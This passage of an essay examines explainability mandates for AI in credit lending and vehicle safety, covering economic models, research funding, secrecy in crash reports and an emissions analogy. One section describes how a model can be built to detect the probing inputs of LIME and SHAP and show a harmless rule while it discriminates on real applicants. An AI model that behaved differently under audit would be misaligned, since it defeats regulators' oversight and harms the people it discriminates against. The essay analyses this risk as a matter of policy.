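The lender would list missed payments first in its letter. The applicant could then check whether the payments were late, and would know what to change before applying again.

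FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested open-source tools and tools from seven companies on four credit card models, the most complex of which was a neural network with several hundred inputs. Some tools reliably identified the inputs that mattered, but none was best at every legal task. The researchers also found that they could evaluate a tool without knowing the true explanation, for example by changing the inputs it named and checking whether the score moved more than when other inputs changed.

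The researchers also found that identifying the largest contributors to a problem did not show them how to fix it. When a model disadvantages a minority group, lenders traditionally look for the inputs that contribute most to the disparity, then remove or adjust them. In the tests, this made predictions worse and barely improved fairness. Software that generated many alternative models and let the lender choose among them did better on both measures, probably because it took more inputs into account.

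Credit law also requires less explanation than an investigator would want from a pedestrian detector. A lender can name missed payments as a reason because that input has a meaning, whereas a single pixel doesn't. The stated reason doesn't explain why the model gives missed payments so much weight, and even an accurate reason can hide discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

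It is now less clear how strictly regulators will apply the duty to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the law itself did not change. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, and its notice did not question the content of any of them, according to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a note from the consumer law centre NCLC.

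Colorado has chosen a duty that is easier to check. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January, banks there must show customers all the data an AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes. A bank can comply with that part of the law without interpretability research.

### Economic models of explanation rules

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask whether a regulator should allow only simple models or allow complex ones and check a simplified explanation of them. In their model, a lender builds a credit score to predict repayment, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups. The regulator cannot take in the whole scoring function, so it sees only a linear regression that approximates the scores using a few variables.

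They assume that both sides measure a score by its squared distance from their own ideal score, that the regulator knows how the data is distributed, and that the regression is an honest summary. The lender then ends up with

score = (part explained by the chosen variables) + (remainder)

The regulator sets the explained part and the lender chooses the remainder. If the two sides disagree about which score is ideal, the regulator does better by allowing complex models whenever

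error in explaining (f − f_R) < error in explaining f_R

Here f is the lender's ideal score and f_R is the regulator's. Each error is the smallest possible for a regression on a few variables. If such a regression can fit the disagreement with an error of 1, but the regulator's ideal score only with an error of 5, banning complex models would leave the regulator worse off.

The usefulness of an explanation depends heavily on which variables it includes. Suppose a lender and its regulator agree about past defaults, but the regulator fears that borrowers with a credit line secured on their home, who usually repay in normal times, will default in a recession. A regression on past defaults might summarise the lender's score best overall and still miss this disagreement. Blattner and colleagues recommend focusing the explanation on whatever the lender and regulator disagree about.

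The test used boosted trees with 518 variables on about 300,000 credit files. The table shows how much more likely the lender was to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants.

| Rule | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model only | 3.5 points |
| Complex model, explanation that best summarises the score | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, explanation aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

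The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. For lending, this is good evidence against requiring simple models, at least when they are regressions on a few variables. Rudin's readable models are often more flexible than that.

The result is harder to apply to accidents because it concerns conflicting aims. NHTSA and a carmaker both want the detector to recognize the man under the umbrella, and neither knows why it failed. They might still give different weight to wet evenings. In the theory, this difference causes no conflict, because a sufficiently flexible model makes the best possible prediction in every situation. But that conclusion does not account for limited data, so it may not hold for a detector trained on very few images of umbrellas.

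Blattner and colleagues also consider fining firms for bad outcomes. Fines can help, but they come after the outcome, and regulators cannot easily tell whether a bad choice or bad luck caused it. That leaves a role for explanations that regulators can check before a system is in use.

Mohammadi and colleagues study competition between two firms that sell decisions made by AI, such as loans. Apart from a fixed amount, a customer's benefit from choosing a firm is

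benefit = θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

where q is the quality of the product, p is its price and θ is how much the customer cares about quality. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full one. The distance d measures how badly the firm's style of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much customers mind a bad fit. Quality costs the firm βq². Explanations cost nothing and do not reduce accuracy.

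Despite the paper's title, requiring some explanation usually raises total welfare in this model, or at least does not lower it, compared with leaving the choice to firms. The harm comes from requiring a *full* explanation when customers care a lot about explanations. If the firms explain in different styles, each has customers who prefer its style and will pay a little more for it. A fuller explanation suits everyone better, so this advantage shrinks and prices fall. When both firms must explain at level ξ, each earns

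profit = t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β)

At ξ = 1, the first term is zero and both firms lose money, so they leave the market and customers lose the product. But if t and β are both 1, profits become negative only when ξ exceeds about 0.986, and unregulated firms would choose about 0.97 anyway. The model therefore gives a reason not to require the last few per cent of an explanation, but it is a weak argument against mandates in general.

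The evidence is even weaker for safety, because the model counts only the welfare of firms and their customers. It leaves out harm to people who did not buy the car, such as the man under the umbrella. The model also assumes that explanations are always true, so it cannot show what happens when a firm can save money by inventing one.

### Who pays for the research

Lenders mostly took their explanation methods from academic research. Researchers at the University of Washington published SHAP in 2017, a year after LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to similar cases. Credit law has had more influence on how people test and adapt these methods. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* judges tools by whether they help lenders manage their models "as required by law", and *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* proposes common definitions for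 the field based on US legal requirements. The industry paid for some of this work, since JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation helped fund FinRegLab's project.

The EU's general data protection law, which had a wider reach, took effect in May 2018 and requires firms to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. A month later, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, described research on explanations as "soaring" but found no practical technology that worked widely. They warned that without one, the right to an explanation would either have no practical effect or outlaw many systems.

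The timing of the surge in papers is poor evidence that the law caused it. LIME appeared before the EU adopted the law, and deep learning was growing quickly in the same years, which gave researchers many more opaque models to explain. Mohammadi and colleagues trace the term "XAI", for explainable AI, to 2004 and the problem itself to the expert systems of the 1970s. A better test would compare Europe with other regions, before and after the law, on the share of machine learning papers that are about explanations.

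DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the best-known programme of the period, Explainable AI, from 2017 to 2021. It paid university and company teams to develop accurate models that users could understand, because soldiers and analysts had to know when to trust a system's advice. DARPA was acting for future users of the technology, not as a safety regulator. Its programme is evidence that a determined customer can bring about research on explanations even when the law doesn't require them.

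Certification had a more direct effect on two European projects. EASA's EU-funded MLEAP project, which ran from 2022 to 2024, looked for ways to meet the agency's own objectives for machine learning. Airbus Protect, a French national testing laboratory and the software company Numalis studied whether training data is representative, how well models generalise and how robust they are. In Germany, KI Absicherung, a publicly funded project led by Volkswagen, worked from 2019 to 2022 on a safety argument for networks that detect pedestrians. In both cases, people who needed evidence for approval helped decide what researchers would study. But MLEAP studied what an applicant must show before a system enters service, not how to find the internal cause of a particular failure.

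SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) proposes a German national research centre to remove barriers that "currently block certifiability". Its industrial contributors came from companies including Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen. Explainability is one of its eight groups of research problems; others include safe design and operating conditions. The contributors had sent an earlier version to the German research ministry in December 2021, and two years later the centre was still only planned. Certification had given these firms a reason to want the research, but they were looking to the government for a framework to do it in. Because the roadmap was a proposal for funding, its contributors also had good reason to stress how serious the barriers were.

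No safety regulator had required the interpretability work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it is not evidence that root cause requirements lead to such work.

### Untrue explanations and withheld ones

A firm can meet a requirement to explain its model by giving a false explanation. Slack and others, cited by Blattner and colleagues, showed in 2020 how a developer could deceive both LIME and SHAP. These explanation methods test a model on artificially altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. The developer builds a model that discriminates by race on real applicants but uses a harmless rule when an input looks artificial, so the explanation describes only the harmless rule.

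This takes deliberate fraud, but a firm can get a similar result without meaning to deceive anyone. If it tries five explanation methods and submits only the one whose picture looks most sensible, the regulator never learns that the other four disagreed. Requiring the firm to choose its method before the failure, or to report every method it tried, would make this kind of selection harder.

Secrecy causes a different problem. Popa reported in September that Tesla had blacked out details, including the software version, from its reports on the two fatal motorway crashes of October 2025, claiming that these details were confidential business information. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes redactions in another case, in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a highway and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD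 engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deaths in crashes where Tesla had recorded its driver assistance as engaged.

An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash. NHTSA can see the details that are redacted from the public, so it may know much more than outsiders do. Firms can also have legitimate secrets, such as how they design and train their networks, but a software version number probably wouldn't help a competitor much.

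Secrecy hinders research because other carmakers cannot check their own systems for undisclosed faults, and academics cannot test undisclosed explanations. It also weakens the commercial reward that supporters of mandates count on, because a carmaker gains no advantage over competitors from better explanations if customers never see them. Aviation is more open because public authorities publish their accident reports.

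### The comparison with car emissions

Supporters of a mandate can point to the US exhaust limits of the 1970s. The threat of fines was credible, since a carmaker could owe up to $10,000 for every car that broke the rules. The government also helped make catalytic converters practical by requiring filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the converters.

Interpretability is a less promising subject for such a law because nobody yet has a method that reliably finds the internal cause of a network's failure. By 1970, engineers already knew that a catalyst could clean exhaust gases, and they still had to make one cheap and durable enough for a car.

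Companies can cheat even on exhaust measurements, which are much easier to check than explanations. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and run more cleanly during them, much as Slack's model detected artificial inputs.

The emission limits also restricted the harmful emissions themselves. A car that emits less carbon monoxide is less dangerous to people nearby, even if its manufacturer doesn't understand the chemistry. An explanation prevents an injury only if it leads to a repair that works, and the school bus violations after Waymo's recall show that this isn't guaranteed.

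Regulators could follow the 1970s exhaust limits more closely by setting a limit on repeated failures and testing whether each firm meets it. The exhaust limits left carmakers free to choose their technology, and Honda met the 1975 standard by redesigning its engine, without a catalytic converter. Under a limit on repeated failures, a carmaker could likewise add LiDAR and a braking monitor without finding out why its detector missed a pedestrian. That might protect pedestrians just as well, but it would not produce any interpretability research.
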